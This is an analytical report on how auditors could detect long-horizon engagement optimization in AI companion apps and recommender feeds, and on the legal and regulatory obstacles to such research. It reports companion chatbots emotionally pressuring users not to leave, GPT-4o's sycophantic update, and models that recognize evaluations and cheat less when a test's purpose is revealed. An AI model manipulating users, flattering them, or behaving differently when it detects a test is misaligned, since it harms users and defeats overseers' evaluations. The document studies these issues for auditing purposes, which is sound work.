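In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six apps respond to farewells. They held 200 short conversations on each app, starting afresh every time so that the app's memory of earlier chats couldn't affect the result. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the user's side for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people judged whether the app's reply pressed the user to stay.

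| App | Replies that pressed the user to stay | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 of 200 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 of 200 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 of 200 | 31% |
| Character.ai | 53 of 200 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 of 200 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 of 200 | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37.4% covers only the first five apps. The share falls to 31% when the figure also covers Flourish, a wellness app the researchers included because they expected it to behave differently.

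To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues built a companion on GPT-4 and had 1,161 Americans chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a farewell and received either a neutral reply or one of five kinds of pressing reply taken from the apps. After that, they could leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

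| Reply to the goodbye | Share of pressing replies in the apps | Average time spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Demanding an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Hinting at something more to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
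| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |

All five kinds of reply kept people chatting longer. The hint worked mainly by making people curious, and was as effective after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one. Anger also led people to write more, often to object. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. In a sample of conversations that continued, three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

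The apps' mixture of tactics doesn't look like the product of effective optimization over any horizon. A system that maximised time after a goodbye would mostly hint that it had more to say, because that kept people longest. A system that maximised retention would probably do the same, since the hint didn't make people more inclined to quit. Yet the apps used it in only 16% of the replies that pressed users to stay, and the tactic they used most was one of the two weakest. Grabbing the user's arm added 47 seconds. If it also drove away one user in a hundred who would otherwise have spent another 30 hours in the app, the average loss would be 18 minutes per user. This is only weak evidence against a retention target, because regular users may react differently from people paid to chat with a stranger, and people who say they would quit a fictional app might not quit a real one.

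### Where a pressing reply can come from

Most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so their makers have a reason to keep people talking. A company could reward its model during training for keeping users longer, or choose whichever version brings back the most users. But language models also learn from human writing, which includes friends asking "leaving already?" and role-play in which one character grabs another's arm to stop them from leaving. A model could imitate this behavior without being rewarded for keeping users.

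The reply may also come from the persona, the written description of the character that the model plays. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose at random among popular characters shown on the screen. If many of these were jealous lovers, replies that press the user to stay would be in character. The app could still be selecting for retention by displaying most prominently the characters people return to most, even if nobody trained the model to delay a goodbye.

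De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from optimization, developers' prompts or side effects of fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). They cite Flourish's score of zero as evidence that a company's intentions shape how its app behaves. The score does show that a companion app can respond to a goodbye without pressuring the user to stay. But Flourish probably differs from the other apps in persona, instructions and training, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

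Auditors can investigate this more easily on a chatbot than on a feed, because they can cheaply ask a chatbot the same question hundreds of times. On an app that lets users write characters, an auditor could create a calm librarian with no attachment to the user, then give the same description to a downloadable model that nobody has tuned for retention. Suppose 10% of the downloaded model's replies press the user to stay, compared with 30% of the app's. Imitation and the persona could account for the first 10 points, and the other 20 would probably come from something the company had added. By the rule of thumb used earlier for retention tests, about 64 conversations with each model would be enough to detect the difference. The addition might be a hidden instruction to be affectionate rather than a reward for keeping users.

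The auditor could also vary the time left on a subscription, as in the paired-account test. One account might have a subscription that ends tomorrow and the other a subscription with eleven months left, with identical conversations on both. Neither conversation should mention the end date. A person might reply tearfully to a user who says this is their last chat, so a tearful reply from the app wouldn't be evidence of planning. If the replies differed without any such announcement, the app would have to be using account information to choose them. That could be long-horizon optimization or a simple marketing rule. Finding no difference would be only weak evidence against long-horizon optimization, because the model may never receive the subscription data.

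### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. An outsider could reasonably have suspected that OpenAI had tuned it to keep people coming back. OpenAI later explained part of what had happened.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains such models, a process in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals rate each reply, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

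For example, suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the user-rating signal gives them 5 and 9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, and it presented its explanation as an early assessment.

The training signals that OpenAI names, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or liked, all apply to a single reply, so by this account the training was myopic. An auditor who concluded that the model was trained for users' approval would have been partly right, but one who inferred a horizon of months would have gone beyond the evidence. OpenAI may have looked further ahead when it chose among versions, because its A/B tests also tracked usage patterns such as whether people returned daily.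 An auditor who saw only the replies could not have distinguished the effects of training from those of this choice.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. It didn't say how it would measure that satisfaction or over what period, so outsiders can't check whether the optimization horizon became longer.

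On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. It did not begin restoring the older model until Monday. An auditor who noticed less flattery on Monday morning might have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had retrained the model.

### What chat logs show about months of use

Logs of real conversations could reveal changes too slow to appear in a test with four exchanges. They contain each reply in full but not the replies the model could have written instead, and a user's copy may not include the model's hidden instructions.

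De Freitas and colleagues measured how often people say goodbye in three sets of conversation logs. Farewells appeared in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish. They also appeared in 12% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment, in which 314 people talked to a companion every day for a week. The audit of pressing replies therefore covers a situation that did not arise in most of these conversations.

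Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell, which the researchers interpret as a sign that engaged users tend to announce their exit. But a word like "bye" also has more chances to occur in a longer conversation, and a chatbot that delays people after they say goodbye makes the conversation longer.

None of these analyses shows how individual users change over months. The Cleverbot logs come from two separate days, and the experiment lasted a week. The Flourish logs cover a year, but the analysis pools the conversations instead of following each user.

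With a year of donated logs from the same people, researchers could check whether a chatbot's replies to goodbyes become more insistent as users grow attached. They would have to separate this from the effects of model changes, since OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year. An update reaches most users at around the same time, while an effect of long use would appear at different dates for people who joined in different months. If only people who kept using the app donated logs, the sample would be unrepresentative, as with the donated TikTok histories. Conversations that users publish would be even less representative, because people tend to share the striking ones.

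The most important gap in the evidence on horizons is whether replies that press users to stay also bring them back later. De Freitas and colleagues stopped measuring ten minutes after the goodbye and asked people about quitting instead of observing it. Outsiders could run a longer field experiment on an app that lets users write characters. They could randomly assign volunteers to two versions of a character, only one of which is instructed to accept every goodbye, and record return visits for several weeks. If half the volunteers would return in a given week anyway, detecting a change of 5 percentage points would take about 1,600 people in each group. Like other field experiments, this one wouldn't show what the company selects for.

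### When a model recognizes a test

TikTok can identify a bot from its internet connection or behaviour. A language model can also recognize a test from the text of the conversation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, in 96% of runs of one test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

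A model may consider that it is being tested without behaving differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, so being tested doesn't always make a model look better than it is. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

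A small, tentative experiment fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour", which partly revealed the task's purpose. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's hardly changed.

Anthropic also found that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a choice it made. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction, so an auditor can't simply correct the results for the effect.

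These findings come from general-purpose models, mostly in tests of agents, and don't show how often a companion app recognizes an auditor. They do suggest that auditors should hide what they are looking for. The plain farewells that De Freitas and colleagues sent probably revealed little about the purpose of the test. However, they had GPT-4o play the user and told it to keep asking follow-up questions, which might have made its messages look artificial. Auditors could check whether an app treats their bots differently by comparing the replies the bots receive with replies to real people's goodbyes in logs from the same app and month.

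### Looking for plans inside an agent

Researchers who can see inside a model have another way to study its goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, navigated small mazes. The model made more mistakes in larger mazes, which might suggest that it pursued the goal less consistently. The researchers then trained a decoder to reconstruct the model's map of the maze from its activations, the numbers it computes as it works. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the decoded map. Many of the mistakes may therefore have come from a poor map, and someone who saw only the moves couldn't have known this.

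Behaviour can also suggest a goal that nobody assigned. The researchers placed a useless key in some mazes. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. If a companion app had learned a phrase from human goodbyes, an auditor could make the same kind of mistake by treating the phrase as evidence of a retention target.

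The researchers also tried to decode the model's next ten moves from its activations. Just before the model acted, the decoder predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly at most 7% of the time, using activations recorded before the model began to reason. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, so the activations contained some information about later moves, but this information faded within a few steps. The model may have planned further ahead than the decoder could detect.

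*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measured how fully models use their abilities on an assigned task. Most of the models tested, in early 2025, didn't use them fully. For example, models measured the height of a block less carefully when measuring was only one step in building a tower. The paper also cites Hong and others (2023), who found that language models didn't optimize for how a conversation would turn out after several turns. If that were still true, any long-horizon optimization in a chatbot would have to come from its training or from the company's choice among versions. But the models in the 2023 study are more than three years old, and AISI describes today's agents as carrying out long, multi-step tasks.

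In both goal-directedness studies, the researchers told the model its goal. An auditor of a companion app is looking for a goal that the company may not have disclosed, usually without access to the model's activations. Even if the company built its app on a public model, outsiders could examine only the original, not the tuned version, which would contain the effects of any training for retention.

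## Platform terms, lawsuits and pressure on auditors

Most of the bot and browser-extension audits described so far probably broke the terms of service of the platforms they studied. Facebook and YouTube forbid automated data collection without permission, and Facebook also requires people to use their real identity. A sock puppet on Facebook breaks both rules, because software runs the account and its owner is invented. Kaplan and colleagues' cloned TikTok accounts went further by reporting viewing that never took place.

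Platforms also treat browser extensions as automated collection because they copy pages automatically, even though the account belongs to a real person reading their own feed. Data donation avoids this problem because users ask the company for a file that European law, for example, entitles them to. Field experiments can avoid part of it. Gauthier and colleagues paid people to switch feeds on X, which only required changing a setting, but the extension that recorded the posts was open to the same objection as any other.

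### Two browser extensions in 2021

Facebook publishes an archive of political advertisements, but in 2020 the archive left out most information about whom each advertiser had targeted. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University's Ad Observatory therefore recruited about 16,000 volunteers to install an extension that copied the ads they saw, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing them. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the researchers stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut them off from the ad archive's data interface and from CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking public posts.

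Facebook argued that the extension collected information about people who had not installed it, and that a 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obliged it to act. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names were already public, and that the browser maker Mozilla had reviewed the code and recommended the extension. The FTC then wrote to Facebook that the settlement didn't bar exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook did not reinstate the accounts in response. The dispute led to the founding of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research in 2022, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's ruling in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a later case about visas.

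AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, ended a similar study of Instagram, which Facebook also owns, in July 2021. About 1,500 volunteers had installed an extension that recorded the posts in their feeds. The group's first results, from 2020, compared what selected accounts posted with what Instagram showed the volunteers who followed them. Pictures of women in swimwear or underwear and of bare-chested men appeared in 21% of the posts but 30% of those shown to the volunteers. Facebook called the research flawed.

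In May 2021, Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the extension broke its terms and also broke European privacy law by collecting data about people who hadn't agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch answered that it received only what volunteers saw in their own feeds and deleted other people's data on arrival. It still closed the project and erased the data it had collected, because it didn't want to risk a lawsuit against a company with Facebook's resources. Facebook denied having threatened to sue.

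### The platforms' case

Facebook had good reason to be wary of researchers who collect data through volunteers. In 2014 an academic got about 270,000 people to install a personality quiz that also collected data about their friends. The quiz gathered information on up to 87 million people, and much of it went to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion over its handling of users' privacy. An extension that copies a feed can also record posts that friends meant for a small group, and Facebook can't see what happens to the copy.

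The security argument mainly concerns bots. Platforms remove fake accounts run by spammers, fraudsters and governments, and an auditor's accounts look much the same to the platform. If a company exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, others would make the same claim. Bots can also affect real users, because recommenders learn partly from the bots' views and likes.

The privacy argument is much weaker for some methods than for others. A bot that watches public TikTok videos collects almost no information about private individuals, and a test conversation with a companion app contains only the auditor's words and the app's replies. An extension can remove friends' names and posts before any data leaves the volunteer's computer. A platform could review the code to confirm this, so it wouldn't have to ban all extensions to protect its users.

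### When breaking the terms is a crime

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed one's authorized access. Companies can also sue under it. For years, researchers didn't know whether breaking a website's terms was enough to violate the law.

In Sandvig v. Barr, researchers who wanted to test job websites for discrimination challenged the CFAA. They planned to create fictitious applicants who differed in characteristics such as race, much as an auditor creates sock puppets with different habits. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington held that merely violating a consumer website's terms isn't a crime under the CFAA, so the researchers could go ahead. But other courts don't have to follow this decision, because it came from a single trial court.

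The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in Van Buren v. United States (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The court held that he hadn't violated the CFAA, because the law depends on whether someone may enter a part of a computer system, not on why they enter it. The court compared this to a gate that is either up or down. It left open whether a written rule can close the gate or only a technical barrier, such as a password.

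An older decision suggests that a letter may be enough to make further access unauthorised. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), summarised by Mondaq, a company had kept using Facebook after being told to stop. Its users had willingly shared their passwords, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could withdraw the company's permission and that continued access was then unauthorised. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where most large platforms are based.

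The same court took a more favourable view of users' software in August 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Techdirt's *9th circuit* reports that Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, and that Perplexity got around Amazon's block by not identifying the software. The court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win its CFAA claim. According to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the court reasoned that the assistant is a tool and that it is the user who accesses Amazon, from their own computer. This distinguished the case from Power Ventures, and from a dispute between Facebook and BrandTotal, a company that collected advertising data through a browser extension.

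By this reasoning, when volunteers record their own feeds with an extension, it is the volunteers who access the platform, not the researchers who wrote the extension. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* welcomes the decision as a win for independent research. The institute had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law. But the judges limited their ruling to the facts before them. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that a toolmaker could still become legally responsible by doing too much to help its users, and that nobody knows how much is too much. An extension that sends every page to a university's server might make the researchers responsible.

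The decision does little to help sock-puppet audits, because the auditors are themselves the users. Auditors are safest under the CFAA while the platform still allows their accounts. If it has disabled the accounts and sent a letter, as Facebook did with the New York University researchers, opening new ones looks much more like unauthorized access.

### Public pages, logged-in feeds and contracts

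In 2022, the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ, a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles, probably hadn't violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because anyone could read those profiles. Later that year, a trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors had used fake accounts to log in. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. In 2024, the same trial judge found that Facebook's terms didn't prohibit the data company Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out.

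Someone studying public posts can therefore stay logged out and avoid much of the legal risk. An auditor of a recommender usually can't, because the platform personalises the feed for each account, and opening an account means accepting the terms. YouTube is a partial exception, since it also uses cookies to personalise recommendations for logged-out users. But a test of planning needs the platform to recognise the same user for months, which is far more reliable with an account.

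The Perplexity ruling doesn't change this, because the court noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. A platform could close a volunteer's account or sue an auditor for breach of contract, though to win damages it generally has to show that the breach caused a loss. Goldman says that companies need to be able to keep hostile visitors out, but that they will claim more of this power than they need, and ordinary users could then break a contract without realising it.

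X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate tested how much a company can recover in damages. The centre, a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, had used software to collect public tweets from accounts that Twitter reinstated after Elon Musk bought it. It had also used another organisation's login for Brandwatch, a commercial service that analyses tweets. X sued in July 2023 for breach of its terms and under the CFAA, among other claims. Kolodny's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out* reports that X accused the group of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. X sought compensation for lost advertising. The centre replied that X was trying to punish criticism.

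The judge agreed and dismissed the case in March 2024. He ruled that X couldn't recover its alleged losses under contract because they came from how advertisers reacted to the reports, not from the collection of the tweets. X also hadn't shown the kind of technical damage that the CFAA requires. X appealed. At a hearing in autumn 2026, one Ninth Circuit judge questioned the contract damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

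This case has lasted more than three years, even though it concerned public posts and the defendant had strong free-speech arguments. Winning in one country may not end a dispute either. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit allowed X to continue suing another watchdog, Media Matters, in Ireland (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*).

X's terms of November 2024 also set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone accesses by automated means within a day. An audit with 1,000 bots, each reading 500 posts a day, would reach only half a million. The clause is therefore aimed at bulk scrapers, but X separately forbids any scraping without its consent.

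### The closing of research tools

Researchers once had official ways to collect some of this data. Until 2023, Twitter let academics download up to 10 million tweets a month for free. Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle in 2024. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a growing gap since then between the demand for independent evidence and researchers' means of producing it.

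Both tools helped show which posts a feed could choose from. An auditor who suspects that a feed gave up some engagement today for more later needs to know which more engaging posts it could have shown instead. But neither tool showed what a particular person saw, so neither could have revealed a feed's planning horizon.

In a report with Boutopoulou as lead author, a British taskforce examined three alternatives: collecting public pages, data donation, and an independent body with legal powers to obtain data from platforms and pass it to researchers. The first two already exist. The taskforce wants clearer guidance on collecting public pages and, eventually, legal protection for it. It also hopes to make donation continuous, which would suit studies of retention better than a file that covers only the past. The independent body would take years to set up, though a 2025 law gives the British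 government the power to start. In the United States, senators have reintroduced a bill on researchers' access.

### Visa restrictions

The government has also put pressure on researchers in the United States. In 2023 a House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied disinformation, on the theory that its research was censorship. The observatory lost its funding and leadership and wound down.

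In May 2025 the State Department said it would refuse visas to foreigners it considered complicit in censoring Americans. That December, it told consular officers to look for visa applicants who had worked on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation, compliance or "trust and safety", the field that deals with abuse on platforms. Later that month, Secretary of State Marco Rubio barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four leaders of groups that study or campaign against online disinformation and abuse from entering the country. Rubio accused all five of organising efforts to make American platforms suppress views they opposed.

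One of the five was Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. He was a permanent US resident, so he also faced deportation. A judge dismissed his lawsuit against deportation on 8 September 2026, ruling that she lacked jurisdiction. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *We will not be silenced* (2026) quotes her as writing that he "very well may have valid causes of action". The group asked her to extend the order protecting him from detention.

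The researchers' coalition had more success with a separate challenge to the policy. On 14 July 2026 the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that it probably violates the First Amendment by penalising people for their viewpoint. The government had argued that the policy covered only visas, that Ahmed's deportation was an individual decision, and that the coalition members' fears were mere anxiety. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* lists a further order of 4 November that clarified what the suspension covers.

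Studying how far ahead a feed plans is separate from content moderation work, but many of the same people and organisations do both. According to the coalition's evidence, some members who aren't US citizens have narrowed their research, avoided international travel or refused to be named on its reports. The coalition stopped holding events in the United States and shelved planned workshops on data access. These accounts come from one side of a lawsuit, but the judge found them convincing enough to suspend the policy.

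### What this does to long studies

An audit that runs for months is more exposed to all these pressures than one that takes a week. Suppose a platform closes 1% of an auditor's accounts each day, at random. The paired-account test of planning works only if both accounts in a pair stay open.

| Length of study | Accounts still open | Pairs still complete |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 93% | 87% |
| 30 days | 74% | 55% |
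| 60 days | 55% | 30% |
| 180 days | 16% | 3% |

To finish six months with 100 complete pairs, the auditor would have to start with about 3,700, and the platform could detect a group of that size more easily.

The closures probably wouldn't be random, either. In each pair, one account opens the app every evening and the other stays away for weeks, so the platform has many more chances to detect that the first is a bot. If the platform limits suspected bots without closing their accounts, that alone could make the two feeds differ, and the auditor might mistake the difference for planning.

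Extensions avoid fake accounts, but few studies recruit enough people to measure retention. If AlgorithmWatch had divided its 1,500 volunteers into two equal groups, and half of them would have returned in a given week anyway, the smallest change it could have reliably detected would have been about 7 percentage points. With 16,000 volunteers, the New York University team could have detected a change of about 2 points, which is about 100 times the size of Kuaishou's change. Platforms can run far larger experiments. In 2021 Twitter published one on several million users, which found that its algorithm favoured right-wing parties' content in six of seven countries. But AlgorithmWatch points out that few companies are credible enough for people to take their research on themselves seriously.

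Outside findings also need repeating. In July 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that TikTok had drawn the newspaper's bots into "rabbit holes" of similar videos. By December, Finnish researchers had repeated the experiment without finding the effect. Repeats are rare because they take months of work, and legal pressure can also remove the data a later team would need for comparison. When AlgorithmWatch erased the records of its Instagram project, the project had run for about 16 months, long enough to look for slow changes in what the same volunteers were shown.

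## European access rules and the Commission's case against TikTok's feed

When Facebook objected to AlgorithmWatch's Instagram extension in 2021, the group had no legal right to get the information from Facebook instead. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which became fully applicable in February 2024, gives researchers such a right. Its strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, which at least 10% of the EU's population (about 45 million people) use each month. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides which services qualify and can fine them. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), these services must, among other things, assess and reduce their "systemic risks", explain their algorithms to regulators and give researchers access to data.

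Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data. Paragraph 12 covers data that is already public. Both academics and researchers at non-profit organisations can use this route, according to *Researchers’ access to data, pursuant to Article 40*, a guide from Romania's regulator, ANCOM. Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, which only vetted researchers can request, meaning those a national regulator has approved for a particular project.

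### What the research interfaces return

Most platforms meet the public-data rule by letting approved researchers search public posts through a research interface. According to conference notes on snurb.info, X rejects about three quarters of applications for access, while TikTok approves about three quarters.

In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) compared what users see with what the platforms' research interfaces return. They ran one sock puppet account on Instagram's Explore feed before the 2024 US election and another on TikTok's For You feed before the 2025 German election, and saved more than 4,000 posts. Between March and June 2025, they looked for the same posts in the research interfaces and could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. For those posts, the interfaces supplied 17% of the data fields that TikTok sends to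 a user's browser and 42% of those that Instagram sends.

The figure for Instagram mostly reflects a rule that Meta has since relaxed. For much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which would exclude 49% of what the sock puppet saw. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The 100-follower threshold would exclude only 2.5%.

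Many of the TikTok posts that the researchers could not retrieve were probably no longer online for anyone. By 4 March 2025, only 77% of the saved posts were still online, close to the 75% that the researchers could retrieve. Among political posts, 54% were still online, compared with 79% of the others. The 17% figure for TikTok's data fields comes from a comparison that other researchers made in July 2023, so it is older than the rest of the study.

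TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete any posts that are no longer available. Someone who used the interface to study a year of recommendations would therefore have to keep deleting evidence from the early months as posts disappeared.

Like CrowdTangle, even a complete interface of this kind couldn't reveal a planning horizon, because it doesn't show what a particular person saw.

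### How to request non-public data

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), in force since October 2025, sets the detailed rules for vetted researchers. Researchers apply through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which is Ireland for TikTok and most other large platforms. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes the final assessment for these platforms whichever regulator receives the application, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

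Each applicant must prove that they belong to a research organisation, declare their independence from relevant commercial interests and promise to publish the results free of charge. The application must also disclose the project's funding, describe the data, explain why the study needs that much data for that long and set out how the researchers will protect it. The regulator has 80 working days to decide, though it can extend this in justified cases. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request that specifies the deadline and the means of access.

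The platform can ask the regulator to change the request on two grounds: it doesn't have the data, or access would create a serious weakness in its security or in the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. Commercial considerations don't automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify stricter conditions, such as requiring the researchers to work in a secure computing environment without receiving a copy of the data.

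If the regulator turns down the change, the platform has five working days to propose mediation, which the regulator can decline. If the regulator accepts, the two sides have 20 working days to start mediation and at most 40 more to finish it. With the first 80, the process can take 145 working days, or nearly seven months, plus the time the regulator takes to consider the platform's objection.

### Records that would show a horizon

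The delegated regulation gives examples of data that researchers can request, some of which would be directly relevant to how far ahead a feed optimizes.

| Record | What it could show | Does the regulation name it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Whether a model predicts the next click or a return next week | No, but "data used to personalise recommendations" might cover them |
| Reward weights and discount factor | How much the model counts each response, now and later | No |
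| Results of A/B tests | Whether the company keeps versions for their early or their later effects | Yes |
| Individual viewing and engagement histories | What people saw and when they returned | Yes |

Researchers can ask for records outside these examples, but it isn't clear that a weight or a discount factor counts as data. According to a summary of Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data", and platforms prefer a narrow reading limited to predefined, aggregated datasets. A company would probably also call its weights a trade secret.

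Researchers might learn about labels indirectly, because platforms must supply documentation, such as codebooks and changelogs, with the data. If a dataset had a column for the predicted chance that a user returns within seven days, the codebook would have to explain it. Researchers would then know that TikTok or YouTube makes this prediction, but not how much it counts in the ranking.

Test results could be the most useful of these records because they concern the choices of the people who tune the feed. Suppose a company hands over 1,000 tests and a list of the changes it launched. In most tests, watch time in the first week and return visits after two months moved in the same direction, so we can't infer the company's horizon from those launches. But in 60 tests, watch time fell and return visits rose, and in another 60 the opposite happened. If the company launched 45 of the changes that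 increased return visits and only 10 of those that increased watch time, it evidently gave weight to the later effect. The reasoning is the same as with videos A and B, except that here the engineers make the choice.

Several things could spoil this study. The regulation mentions test results, but not the decisions that followed. It refers to tests of "new features" before deployment, and a company might argue that a changed weight isn't a feature. Many tests end after a few days or weeks, so the two-month figures may not exist. The company may also have launched some changes to please advertisers, in which case their effect on return visits was incidental.

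The researchers would also have to connect the study to a systemic risk, since Article 40 allows access for no other purpose and a long planning horizon isn't a systemic risk in itself. A study of whether tuning for return visits encourages compulsive use should qualify, because the DSA's definition of systemic risk includes serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

### Requests so far

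In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the first applications. Their team of three, from two Dutch universities, wanted TikTok's data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and received a rejection on 19 February 2026.

The Irish regulator found fault with five of the seven parts of the application. The team hadn't proved their status as researchers, shown enough independence from commercial interests or met the security requirements. They also hadn't justified the amount of data and the period it covered, or explained how they would publish results without exposing personal data. Goanta and Iamnitchi work full time at universities, but they hadn't proved their status because their documents weren't in English or Irish, the only languages the regulator accepts.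 They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and data protection officers from the start.

Some of these requirements would be harder to meet for a study of horizons, which would need many months of individual histories and so would have more personal data to justify and protect. Applicants would also have to describe records they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data to help with this, but Bruns's notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS call the catalogues "underdeveloped and highly superficial" (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

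Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They hadn't approved any by 16 September, according to Bruns's report on Weller's talk. This means no researcher had obtained non-public data this way nearly eleven months after the portal opened.

### The right to one's own data

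Data donation doesn't depend on Article 40. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and Article 20 lets them get the data they have provided in a machine-readable form and transfer it elsewhere. Donors don't need permission from the platform or a DSA regulator, but the researchers must still follow privacy law.

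In principle, Article 15 also covers what a company has inferred about someone. If TikTok stored a prediction that a user had a 30% chance of leaving within a month, that would be personal data. The donated viewing histories described earlier contained nothing like this. A company might say that it calculates such predictions when it needs them and doesn't keep them.

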